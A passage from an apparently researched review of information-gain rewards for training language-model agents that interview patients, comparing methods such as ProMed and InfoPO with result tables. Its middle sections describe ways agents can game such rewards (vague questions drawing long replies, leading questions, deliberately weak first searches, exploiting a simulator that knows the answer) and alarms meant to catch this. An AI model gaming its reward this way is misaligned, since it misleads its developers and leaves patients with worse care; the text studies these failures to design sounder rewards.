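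The information reward for a question is the total weight of the facts it adds to the agent's summary. *ProMed* multiplies this by 2. A correct final answer is worth another 4 points, of which 3 go to the answer itself and 1 is shared among the questions in proportion to their information. Suppose the agent asks three questions that uncover weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and then answers correctly:

| Step | Information | Share of correct answer | Total |
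|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| Question 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final answer | – | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If the answer is wrong, the agent earns only the 1.40 for information. Even an agent that uncovers every fact in the case can earn at most 2 if its diagnosis is wrong, so a correct answer is always worth more than a complete history.

Training compares each token's reward with the average over all tokens in the group of attempts, so a long answer with a high reward can leave the questions below average. If every attempt in the group went like the one above, with a 200-token answer and 20-token questions, the average would be 2.49. Even the best question would be below that, and training would make it less likely. The trained agents still asked about four questions per case, roughly as many as the untrained model, so the effect was probably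 small or offset by groups with more wrong answers.

### Did ProMed's agents diagnose better?

The researchers trained three small models on two sets of exam questions, MedQA from the United States and CMB from China. The agent started with only the patient's main complaint for MedQA, and it started with half the facts for CMB. The table compares the accuracy of agents trained with GRPO on the outcome reward alone and agents that also had the information reward.

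| Model and test | Outcome reward only | With information reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, MedQA | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedQA | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, CMB | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CMB | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CMB | 51.4% | 59.3% |

Agents trained with the information reward scored higher in all six comparisons. The margins on MedQA are small relative to the uncertainty in each score (about 1.4 points), but two of the three on CMB are too large to dismiss. These figures may understate the reward's effect, because both kinds of agent first learned from example interviews that a search program had selected partly for their information. The "outcome only" agents had therefore already benefited from selection for information.

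A case of psoriatic arthritis illustrates the intended behaviour. The untrained model immediately diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis from the patient's age and how long the symptoms had lasted. The trained agent asked about nail changes, learned that the patient's nails were pitted, and made the correct diagnosis.

The researchers also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA with parts of the reward removed. They tested each version on both MedQA and CMB, which was not used in training.

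| Version | MedQA | CMB (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.11% | 44.49% |
| Full ProMed | 55.60% | 45.48% |
| No information reward | 54.42% | 40.83% |
| All facts weighted equally | 54.55% | 42.73% |

The information reward added only about one point on MedQA. It added almost five on the unfamiliar test, mainly because training without it made the agent worse than the untrained model, while training with it left the agent about where it started. Shapley weighting did better than equal weights on both tests, especially the unfamiliar one.

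The agent's accuracy on MedQA stayed between 55.6% and 59.1% when the researchers replaced the simulated patient with other language models, gave it different personalities, or had a program check its replies. They made these changes only during testing, so the results show that the trained agent can handle other simulated patients. The researchers also concluded that the method doesn't depend on a particular patient simulator during training, but they didn't train the agent with other simulators to test this.

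Five doctors rated the agents' questions without knowing which model had asked them. They scored 25 cases per model for helpfulness, medical relevance, logical order, clarity and safety, and gave the full *ProMed* agent the best ratings overall. This is the most direct evidence that the questions became more clinically relevant, although the doctors did not judge what would have happened to the patients.

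The trained agent did not ask questions in the order that medical schools teach. Instructions to cover symptoms, then past illnesses, then family and social history lowered its accuracy on CMB from 59.3% to 52.8%. The same instructions raised the untrained model's accuracy on MedQA from 40.1% to 47.1%, so the standard order seems to help only before a model has been trained to choose its questions.

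Training also made the agents ask when they didn't need to. The researchers tested them on general questions, some of them ambiguous, about short texts. An agent was right if it asked for clarification of an ambiguous question or correctly answered a clear one.

| Agent | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.2% | 48.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 77.2% | 30.9% |
| Full ProMed | 79.5% | 34.3% |

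The researchers call this a "cautious-proactive" strategy and consider it desirable in medicine. They give the two columns equal weight, which puts the full agent slightly ahead of the untrained one, at 56.9% against 54.2%. But 932 of the 1,055 questions were clear, and counting each question once, the untrained model was right 49.5% of the time and the full agent 39.6%. The agent trained only on outcomes did even worse on clear questions, so the information reward was not the main cause of the drop. Both agents had learned to interview from examples that always lacked important facts, so neither had much practice at recognising when it already had enough information.

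### Scoring the evidence in advance

Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, replace Shapley values with a judgement about each fact. Before training, a language model that knows the true diagnosis scores every finding in the patient's record from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). The agent can order tests as well as ask about symptoms, up to a limit of seven steps. Its evidence score is the share of the record's total points that it uncovers, and the reward in most of the experiments is

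reward = (evidence score + 0.5) × correct − 0.05 × steps / 7

where "correct" is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that finds all the evidence and still gets the diagnosis wrong earns nothing for it. This removes the reward for collecting evidence and then ignoring it, but a group of attempts that all fail again gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. For one model, on rare diseases, the researchers therefore added 0.2 × the evidence score whether or not the diagnosis was right.

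In one case, a man's gallstone had moved into his intestine and blocked it. The findings in his record are worth 16 points in total. A CT scan reveals 12 points' worth, including the abnormal passage from the gallbladder and a mass in the intestine. An endoscopy, which passes a camera through his stomach, reveals the other 4, including the stone itself. If the agent makes the right diagnosis after the CT scan, it earns 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 before the small penalty for steps. If it also orders the endoscopy, it earns 1.50. The extra step reduces the reward by only 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, so the agent earns more by ordering the endoscopy even if the scan has already settled the diagnosis. The reward does not account for an endoscopy being more of a burden on the patient than a question.

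The researchers trained two models and tested them on 81 cases from published reports, mostly of rare diseases, and on 75 hospital cases of three common abdominal conditions.

| Model | Case reports | Hospital cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9% → 39.5% | 48.0% → 54.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.8% → 42.4% | 56.8% → 61.3% |

The improvement is measured against the untrained models, and the researchers didn't report an agent trained only on the diagnosis, so some or all of it could come from ordinary practice at the task. They also trained an agent rewarded for uncovering any fact, important or not. To compare the evidence alone, they had GPT-5.1 make the diagnosis from what each agent gathered. The agent rewarded for any fact gathered more of the record, but more of what it gathered was irrelevant, and GPT-5.1 made fewer correct diagnoses from it.

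They then used a logistic regression to work out which features of the evidence predicted a correct diagnosis in 324 interviews.

| Feature of the evidence | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings with a score of 3 | 9.155 | < 0.001 |
| Share of findings with a score of 0 | −1.706 | 0.107 |
| Share of the whole record uncovered | 1.479 | 0.077 |

A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of critical findings multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. The same rise in coverage multiplied them by about 1.16, an effect that could have been due to chance. Li, Shung and Stadie conclude that the quality of the evidence matters more than its quantity.

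That is plausible, but the regression supports it less strongly than it appears to. A p-value of 0.077 doesn't show that coverage is unimportant. The scoring model also had access to the diagnosis and gave a score of 3 to findings that point directly to that diagnosis. Patients whose records contain such findings are easier to diagnose, so the link may partly reflect easy cases rather than good questioning.

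The scores also work less well when no single finding is decisive. After training, Qwen3-32B diagnosed gallbladder inflammation correctly in 74% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested, but pancreatitis in only 35%, the lowest. Doctors diagnose pancreatitis when a patient has at least two of typical pain, raised enzymes and signs on a scan. Scoring each finding separately can't express that rule. Shapley values could capture at least some of it, because they credit facts for what they add in combination. But Kimi-K2.5 had the same kind of reward and reached 63% on pancreatitis, so the scoring can't fully explain Qwen3-32B's low rate.

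### What does a "no" earn?

Most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack, so a question that checks for one will usually get a negative answer, but that answer is still part of a safe diagnosis. Fansi Tchango and colleagues left precision out of their assessment of questions because an agent has to ask questions with negative answers to rule out severe diseases. Medical systems differ greatly in how they treat such answers.

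| System | Reward when the patient's answer rules out a heart attack |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Slightly negative at the time, though the best policy is unchanged |
| Fansi Tchango and colleagues | A full unit, if a heart attack had been plausible |
| Verma and colleagues | The same as for any other answer, because the program sets the reward before the reply |
| Feng and colleagues | One point, if the patient answers normally |
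| *ProMed* | The weight of that fact, if the case file mentions it, and otherwise nothing |
| Li, Shung and Stadie | Usually nothing |

In the last of these systems, absent findings score 0 unless they confirm the exact form of the disease, as when a scan shows no free air in a patient with uncomplicated diverticulitis. Those findings score 1. In ProMed, the simulated patient says "I don't know" when the case file doesn't cover a question, so an agent gets no information or reward for checking for a danger that the exam's author didn't mention.

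Both methods score a question using the patient's known diagnosis. In the A/B/C example, Question 2 may receive little or no reward for the 98 in 100 patients without a heart attack, although the agent couldn't have known in advance which patients they were. Its average reward therefore depends on the mix of training cases, as with other rewards that use an answer key. The severity reward comes closest to accounting for the harm of a missed heart attack, but it counts every severe disease equally.

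## How can an agent earn information reward without helping the patient?

The formulas imply several ways an agent can earn information reward without helping with the task, but experiments have shown only some of these. The clearest observed cases come from customer service, document search and legal reasoning. In medical interviews, most of the risk has been predicted but not yet observed.

### When more reward means a worse result

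Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average total reward. Information gain meets this definition in the earlier A/B/C example. A and B are harmless, C is a heart attack with a probability of 2%, Question 1 asks about B and Question 2 asks about C. Suppose each question also costs the patient 0.1.

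| Questions asked | Information gained | Expected result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.0 |
| Question 1 | 1.00 bit | −2.1 |
| Question 2 | 0.14 bits | −0.1 |
| Both | 1.12 bits | −0.2 |

Question 1 brings more information than Question 2 and a worse result.

A reward can omit part of the goal and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, the omitted parts together must not matter more than any single part the reward includes. Information gain omits the harm of a missed heart attack, which outweighs everything else in the diagnostic example.

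The definition says that a bad step exists, and training may never take it. *Correlated Proxies* therefore sets a threshold, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

The reference is an agent that asks nothing. An agent that can ask only one question will choose Question 1 and end at −2.1, below the threshold of −2.0. An agent that can ask both questions ends at −0.2, well above the threshold, although it wasted one.

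More training on a proxy often improves results at first and then worsens them, and the decline can be sudden. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges. As a language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the distance and then declined.

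But the curve doesn't have to take this shape. If the agent in the example learns Question 2 first and then adds Question 1, the patient's result goes from −2.0 to −0.1 to −0.2. In the other order, it goes from −2.0 to −2.1 to −0.2, getting worse before it gets better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that the outcome depends on which behaviours the proxy's errors favour. A proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no damage. Here the errors favour Question 1, which earns seven times as much reward as Question 2, so training would probably find it first.

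*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule for stopping training before optimizing a proxy reward (here, information gain) starts to reduce the true reward (here, diagnostic usefulness). The rule treats the two rewards as vectors and requires the designer to bound the angle between them. Because it stops training before any reward within that bound could start to fall, it can also give up real improvement. I know of no obvious way to get the bound for diagnostic usefulness, since no program computes it.

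### Broad questions that draw long replies

Kong and colleagues' method, InfoPO, rewards a question when the reply changes the agent's next action. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" might draw a long reply that greatly changes the next action without supplying the information the task requires. To test for this, Kong and colleagues took the 10% of turns with the highest information reward and counted the targeted questions, which asked for a specific item the task required, such as a customer ID, and the generic questions, which named no missing item.

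They compared the full method with a version that lacked its "gate", which controls how much the information reward counts.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
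| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Average turns per dialogue | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more information reward than targeted ones, and the dialogues grew by three turns. The agents also did the task less well, as the average benchmark score fell from 0.455 to 0.400 for the larger model and from 0.481 to 0.425 for the smaller one.

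Generic questions aren't always a sign of hacking, though. In Hutson and colleagues' guessing game, open questions raised the success rate sharply, and a patient asked to say more may mention something that no checklist covers. Longer dialogues combined with lower scores are stronger evidence of hacking here.

The gate works on each group of attempts at the same case:

advantage = outcome advantage + β × g × information advantage

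g = 1 / (1 + e^(σ/T))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and β and T are settings. When every attempt has the same outcome, σ is 0 and g is 0.5, its highest value. As outcomes differ more, g falls and the outcome reward dominates.

How far g falls depends heavily on T. If one attempt in five succeeds, σ is 0.4. With T at 0.05, the setting for the long customer-service tasks, g drops to 0.0003, which nearly eliminates the information reward. The other two benchmarks use a T of 0.5, and g drops only to 0.31.

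Because g never exceeds 0.5, removing the gate while keeping β the same also at least doubles the weight on information. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the larger weight rather than its timing. The gate treats a group that always fails the same as one that always succeeds. In both, information is the only remaining learning signal, so an agent that already gets a case right every time still receives updates towards more influential replies.

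Two further tests show the effect of giving information too much weight. Performance was stable with β between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell significantly at 2.0, which Kong and colleagues attribute to excessive information-seeking. When trained without the outcome reward, the larger model still improved on its untrained score of 0.267, but the smaller one ended slightly worse than it began, just below the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*. The smaller model's pass rate on programming tests rose from 27.2% to 34.5%, but the share of retail customer-service tasks it solved fell from 22.5% to 15.2%. Even its score for clarifying vague requests fell, from 1.66 to 1.51.

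### Unpredictable answers that don't matter

The standard example of this route in curiosity research is the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for every observation it fails to predict will keep watching a television that shows random static, because static never becomes predictable. Similarly, an interviewing agent could earn reward by asking a patient with chest pain about last night's dream, because it can't guess the answer, even though the answer has no bearing on the pain.

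When the reward is the exact information gain about the diagnosis, an answer that is independent of the patient's condition has an expected reward of zero, however surprising it is. The risk of rewarding such answers comes from substitutes for exact information gain, such as Hutson and colleagues' measure, which strongly favours new properties, or InfoPO's, which can reward any reply that shapes the next action.

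An agent can also earn reward from irrelevant questions if the designer clips negative rewards to zero. Suppose an irrelevant answer raises or lowers a language model's log-probability for the correct diagnosis by 0.2 nats, with equal chances. The average change is zero, but clipping raises the average reward to 0.1 nats, so ten irrelevant questions earn 1.0 nat on average. Doubling the probability of the correct diagnosis earns only 0.69 nats.

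This remains a possibility for interviewing agents. Auzina and colleagues clipped the reward, and their agents finished games in fewer turns, although the penalty per turn may have helped. The closest evidence of harm comes from *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where agents in grid worlds received a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations. On a simple task, finding a key and opening a door, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without the bonus. With it, they succeeded 100% of the time at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. These worlds had no noisy television, so the result shows only how easily a reward for novelty can distract agents from the task.

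### Questions that move the agent's own belief

A question's wording can change a language model's belief before anyone answers, which is why Li, Wu and Meng removed only the reply from their comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, remove the question as well. They train a small model to write questions for a customer-service agent, with the reward

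reward = log p(correct target, with the question and reply) − log p(correct target, with neither)

For questions to the user, the target is the user's true goal. The first term includes the wording of the question, so a leading question can earn part of the reward by itself.

Suppose a patient has heartburn and the model gives it a probability of 40%. The agent asks, "Does this feel like your usual heartburn?" and the wording alone raises the probability to 60%. The patient replies, "I'm not sure", which lowers it to 55%. The reward is log(55/40), or +0.32 nats, although the reply itself contributed log(55/60), or −0.09 nats.

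Comparing several questions at the same point in a conversation doesn't remove the effect. Their rewards all share the second term, so it cancels, and the ranking depends only on the term that contains the question. The agent doesn't know the correct diagnosis, so naming one earns reward only when the guess is right. This favours questions that name the most common condition over questions that check for the most dangerous one.

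Li, Zhang and colleagues saw the average reward rise from about zero to 0.7 during training, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the replies from that of the questions' wording. Leading questions could therefore have earned some of the reward, though this wasn't observed. Li, Wu and Meng's comparison would prevent an agent from earning reward this way.

### Starting badly in order to improve

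Some rewards depend on how quickly the agent improves, so it can gain from a poor start. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a diagnostic agent that searches medical documents instead of questioning a patient. After each search, a program measures how much the log-probability of the correct diagnosis has risen since the previous search. The agent earns a reward if this rise is larger than the previous rise.

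An agent could exploit this by making a useless first search. To prevent that, the researchers pay nothing for retrieval unless the first search helps. But a first search that barely helps still passes. Suppose the log-probability starts at −3 and two agents both bring it to −1:

| | After search 1 | After search 2 | Rises | Second rise minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0, then 0 | −2.0, so no reward |
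| Slow agent | −2.9 | −1.0 | 0.1, then 1.9 | +1.8, so a reward |

An interviewing agent with this reward would earn the most by saving its decisive question for later. A plain reward for the total rise would score the two agents equally. This way of earning reward is also only a possibility so far, and the reward for a correct diagnosis limits the incentive to use it.

### Questions suited to the simulator or the scorer

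A simulated patient may have information that a real patient lacks. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' training, the simulated user has access to the true goal, which is also the text used to compute the reward. A question that got the simulator to repeat its instructions would earn a large reward. A simulated patient whose case file includes the diagnosis could reveal it the same way.

The safeguard is a strict simulator that reveals information only when asked precise, relevant questions. It wasn't compared with a lenient one, so its effect is unknown. An agent trained this way might learn to avoid the open questions that real patients answer well.

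When Kong and colleagues used a stronger model to simulate the user at test time, the scores of InfoPO's agents rose from 0.552 to 0.558 on one benchmark, from 0.480 to 0.502 on another and from 0.173 to 0.215 on the third. This is evidence that the agents don't rely heavily on one simulator's quirks, although a more competent user also makes some tasks easier.

Cases where optimization raises a score without improving performance on the task are better documented. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was rewarded for surface features of its answers, and every feature changed in the intended direction. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revised prompt that raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary,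 without improving the precision of the defects identified.

Miao and colleagues found a milder case in medicine. They rewarded one version of their search agent whenever it retrieved a document containing the name of the correct diagnosis. By the end of training, its searches found such a document 51.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for an agent trained only on its final answers. Its diagnostic accuracy was almost the same, at 51.8% compared with 51.3%, although the two agents also differed in how they processed documents. With the likelihood-based reward, the agent found such a document 50.8% of the time and its accuracy was 55.8%.

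Updating the reward model may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that produced only a numerical score was over-optimised within 200 training steps in every round, even though the researchers corrected it between rounds. A version that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the problem but helps less each time.

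### Does a frozen scorer help?

Miao and colleagues varied only the scorer, comparing frozen scorers with self-scoring, in which the model being trained measures its own information gain. They reported results out of 100, averaging exact matches with partial credit for related diseases.

| Scorer | MedDDx-Plus (used in training) | MedQA | MedXpertQA | RJUA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 46.4 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
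| Frozen, 3 billion parameters | 59.9 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| Frozen medical model, 32 billion | 61.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 23.0 | 25.2 |

The overall advantage comes almost entirely from the dataset used in training. On the other three datasets, the average is 12.9 with self-scoring and 13.0 with the small frozen scorer. Self-scoring did better than the small frozen scorer on RJUA, which consists of real urology consultations. The researchers conclude that the scorer needs no medical expertise. The overall scores support this conclusion, but the medical scorer was the only one of the five frozen models to beat self-scoring on RJUA.

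Li, Zhang and colleagues instead score with the model in training, because they want to know whether evidence is useful to that model rather than to one with different knowledge. Their system solved 28.2% of tasks, against 23.6% for the best earlier method, but they didn't test a frozen scorer. Li, Wu and Meng tested one and found that it had a large advantage. On balance the evidence favours freezing, mostly because it stabilises training.

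Freezing the scorer doesn't change what the reward measures. Question 1 still earns 1.00 bit if the frozen scorer is accurate, and a leading question can still sway the scorer. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward can reproduce the scorer's "clinical blind spots".

### Separating when to ask from what to ask

Li, Zhang and colleagues' system has another safeguard that may matter more. The model that earns the information reward writes the questions but doesn't control when the system asks them. A separate frozen model samples five interpretations of what the user wants and checks whether they lead to different actions. If they do, the system asks the user. If the goal is clear but the next action isn't, it uses its tools to look for evidence, and otherwise it acts.

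This rule comes close to decision value. In the A/B/C example, A and B both lead to sending the patient home, so uncertainty between them wouldn't trigger a question. But the rule can miss rare emergencies. If the five interpretations were drawn according to the patient's probabilities, at least one would be a heart attack only about 10% of the time, and the system wouldn't ask in the other 90%.

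Replacing this calculation with a direct instruction to a language model lowered the success rate from 28.2% to 25.8%. The system solved 29.4% of tasks with at most 16 checks per conversation and 28.2% with no limit. The researchers suspect that later checks mostly added redundant evidence.

An information reward doesn't discourage an agent from asking the patient for something it could look up, because a patient's recollection of a blood test can reduce uncertainty just as much as the result in their record. In 19,022 steps from customer-service conversations, 89.1% of the uncertainty concerned facts that the agent could look up or work out, and the other 10.9% concerned things only the user knew. On 645 occasions, the agent asked the user for something its tools could have supplied.

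### Question costs and conditional payments

A penalty per question discourages questions that bring little information, but a penalty large enough to deter informative questions that don't affect treatment can also deter useful ones. To deter Question 1, the penalty has to exceed λ × 1.00. With λ at 0.2, that means a penalty above 0.2, almost seven times Murphy and Saenz's 0.03. The agent would then also skip a question with a decision value of 0.10 and a gain of 0.2 bits, since 0.10 + 0.04 is less than 0.2. If the true burden on the patient is 0.03, the agent should have asked that question.

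Another option is to give the information reward only when the final diagnosis is correct, as Li, Shung and Stadie do in most of their experiments. They didn't test this restriction on its own, so their results don't show that it prevents reward hacking.

This is nearly the reverse of InfoPO's gate. When every attempt at a case fails, the conditional reward is zero, while the gate gives information its greatest weight. The conditional reward is safer, but the gate gives the agent more to learn from. Both still favour attempts that collect more information in cases the agent always gets right. A designer could switch off the information reward for those cases, which would at least stop it from lengthening interviews that already succeed.

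### Rewarding a fall in expected regret

Regret is the harm from the chosen action minus the harm from the action that would have been best if the agent had known the patient's condition. For a given belief, the lowest expected regret is

expected regret = L(belief) − Σ P(condition) × lowest cost for that condition

where L is the expected cost of the best action under that belief. Answers don't change the second term on average, so the expected fall in regret equals the question's decision value. In the A/B/C example it is 0 for Question 1 and 2 for Question 2, which is the ranking that information gain gets wrong.

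This reward also fits the potential-based form, with negative expected regret as the potential. If the designer includes the final reward term, it helps the agent learn which questions matter without changing its goal. It also rewards questions that are useful only in combination. In the earlier case where two questions were worthless separately but together lowered the expected loss by 0.62, the first question earns an average of 0 and the second earns 0.62.

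Negative rewards are essential because they keep Question 1, which has no effect on treatment, from earning anything on average. When it reveals that the patient has B, which happens with probability 0.49, expected regret falls by 2. When it rules B out, a heart attack becomes more likely and expected regret rises by 1.92. These changes average out to zero. If the designer replaced negative rewards with zero, Question 1 would earn 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 on average.

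All of this is arithmetic, not an experimental result. The reward requires a table of harms and an accurate belief, and an error in either directly affects the agent. The reward is most practical for narrow tasks such as Murphy and Saenz's.

### Alarms for high reward and low success

The simplest alarm compares the shaped reward with success at the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses this check when a language model writes reward functions for simulated agents. After a short trial run, a program raises the alarm if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, and the language model then revises the reward. The alarm is meant to catch failures like this one: an agent that earned 0.02 for every step forward walked in circles and completed its task only about 5% of the time.

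It also raised false alarms. The researchers repeated four tasks with the alarm switched off, using three training runs for each.

| Task | With the alarm | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 93% | 95% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% |

Success was never higher with the alarm than without it. An agent that is learning slowly can look just like one that is hacking its reward, and an unnecessary revision can spoil a reward that was working. Changing the threshold didn't solve this. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 improved average success on DoorKey 8×8 from 80% to 99% but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%. False alarms would do less damage if a person reviewed each alarm before anyone changed the reward.

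*Better Call Reward* tracks the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over a moving window. The correlation stayed near zero while the proxy rose, which correctly indicated that the two had diverged. A high correlation is weaker evidence that two measures agree. Miao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.977 between one of their information rewards and diagnostic accuracy over 180 training steps, but any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly. Comparing the reward with accuracy across cases at a single stage of training would be a better test.

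Whether an alarm catches the problem also depends on how the designer measures success. Asking Question 1 raises an agent's diagnostic accuracy from 49% to 98%. Its information reward rises too, so neither alarm goes off, even though the agent still sends home every patient with a heart attack. An alarm would catch this only if it tracked missed emergencies separately from overall accuracy.

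## Which reward teaches the safer procedure when the best one is known?

A trained agent that starts asking fewer questions may have become efficient or careless, and the two are hard to tell apart in a real clinic. In a simulator with known probabilities and harms, a program can compute the best next step for every possible record and compare the agent's choice with it. Murphy and Saenz did this for three tasks. Training on the outcome alone made their agents ask too little. Adding an information reward helped in one task, had no clear benefit in the second, and did not prevent the damage in the third.

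### The test

The tasks are acute diagnosis (described at the start), choosing a dose of blood thinner, and deciding whether to refill a prescription. The program finds the best policy by checking how each possible answer would change the best action, and it stops asking when no question is worth its 0.03 penalty. In acute diagnosis, this policy asks 3.9 questions on average and scores 0.161 more than the best single action applied to everyone. Good questions help less in dosing, where the policy asks 2.8 on average and scores 0.075 more.

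The agent is MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model. It trained on 300 simulated cases per task and then interviewed each of 60 new patients 12 times. The test score is the value of the final action minus the question costs, and it does not include the information reward.

This makes the outcome reward and the test score the same formula, so the best policy for that reward is the one the program computed. If an agent trained only on outcomes asks too little, it is because training failed to find that policy, not because a worse policy earns more reward.

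### Acute diagnosis

The first three columns of results below give the average score, the score on high-risk patients, and the share of moderately ill patients for whom at least one of the 12 interviews came within 0.03 of the best policy's score. The outcome-only and information-reward rows are averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Average score | High-risk score | Moderate cases matched | Questions |
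|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With information reward (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Asking and committing trained separately, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| The same, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average score but lowered the score on high-risk patients. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best policy asks about four findings and starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.95 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.83. The outcome-trained agent most often committed prematurely, asking one question and admitting the patient, which scores 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the drop in their score from 0.160 to 0.098 lowered the overall average by only about 0.002.

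Outcome-only training raised the average by 0.034, of which about 0.020 came from asking fewer questions. With question costs added back, so that only the actions count, the average was 0.326 for the untrained agent, 0.340 after outcome-only training and 0.375 with the information reward. The information reward therefore did improve the decisions, and the agent trained with it asked about a quarter of a question more per patient than the one trained on outcomes only.

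The evidence for this is modest. The two kinds of training differ by 0.028 in average score, while the standard deviation between runs of the same kind is 0.024 to 0.027. The result for moderate cases is more convincing, because there were 35 such patients and the gap is wide. On high-risk patients, agents trained with the information reward did only as well as the untrained model. The untrained model sometimes got one high-risk case right. One of the three outcome-only agents could no longer do so, while all three agents with the information reward still could. There were only two high-risk patients, so this result is only an illustration.

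The information-reward agents also asked only about half as many questions as the best policy, and between 1.1 and 1.5 on high-risk patients. Under the earlier asking rule, information credit helps offset the penalty for a question, so an agent that had fully learned this reward should ask at least roughly as many questions as the best policy. Over-questioning is a theoretical risk at λ = 0.2, yet the agent still asked too few questions. The reward seems to have partly corrected for poor learning, and its effect on the goal could not be observed.

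### Training asking and committing separately

Murphy and Saenz suspected that asking and deciding were competing, since another question earns information credit while an early decision saves money. They therefore trained the same model in two phases. In one phase, the model could only ask questions, and they rewarded it for gathering findings that could be used to work out the severity. In the other, it could only choose an action based on those findings, and its reward was the value of that action.

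This produced the best high-risk score in the table, 0.248 at step 40, but by step 60 the score had fallen to 0.158 while the agent was asking even more questions. The researchers chose step 40 by looking at the test results, which inflates its score, and they ran the method only once. Among patients who weren't seriously ill, the share for whom the agent could match the best policy fell from 48% to 4%, because it kept asking questions when it should have stopped.

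Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for each question. Before penalties are subtracted, the actions at step 40 score 0.461, compared with 0.375 for the information reward. At a penalty of 0.03, the extra questions are just worth asking. Above about 0.037 they aren't, and the agent with the information reward scores higher. (This holds the agents' behaviour fixed, although a different penalty would also have changed their training.) The researchers chose the value of 0.03 themselves, and it wouldn't have to be much higher to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

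### Dosing at four values of λ

In the dosing task, the agent weighs the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding and chooses no treatment, a reduced dose or a full dose. Murphy and Saenz trained one agent at each of four values of λ. The "before costs" column adds 0.03 per question back to the average score.

| Agent | Questions | Asked only one | Average score | Before costs | Score, high clot risk |
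|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.061 | 0.396 |
| λ = 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.027 | 0.825 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.044 | 0.556 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.032 | 0.446 |

The agent asked too few questions at λ = 0.03 and too many at λ = 0.2, much as the arithmetic predicted. The quality of its decisions did not follow λ in the same way. At λ = 0.2, it had learned to collect information but not to use it. It asked almost three times as many questions as the outcome-only agent, yet its doses were worth practically the same before the deduction for questions (0.032 compared with 0.030). That deduction accounts for nearly all of its lower score.

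The researchers describe λ = 0.1 as the best calibrated setting because its average of 2.67 questions is close to the best policy's 2.8. But that average combines one-question interviews with much longer ones. If 62% of interviews contained a single question, the rest must have averaged at least 5.4, in a task with only six findings to ask about. The untrained model also averaged close to 2.8, and its longer interviews averaged more than seven questions, so it must sometimes have repeated itself. Matching the best policy's average is therefore weak evidence that an agent asks when it should.

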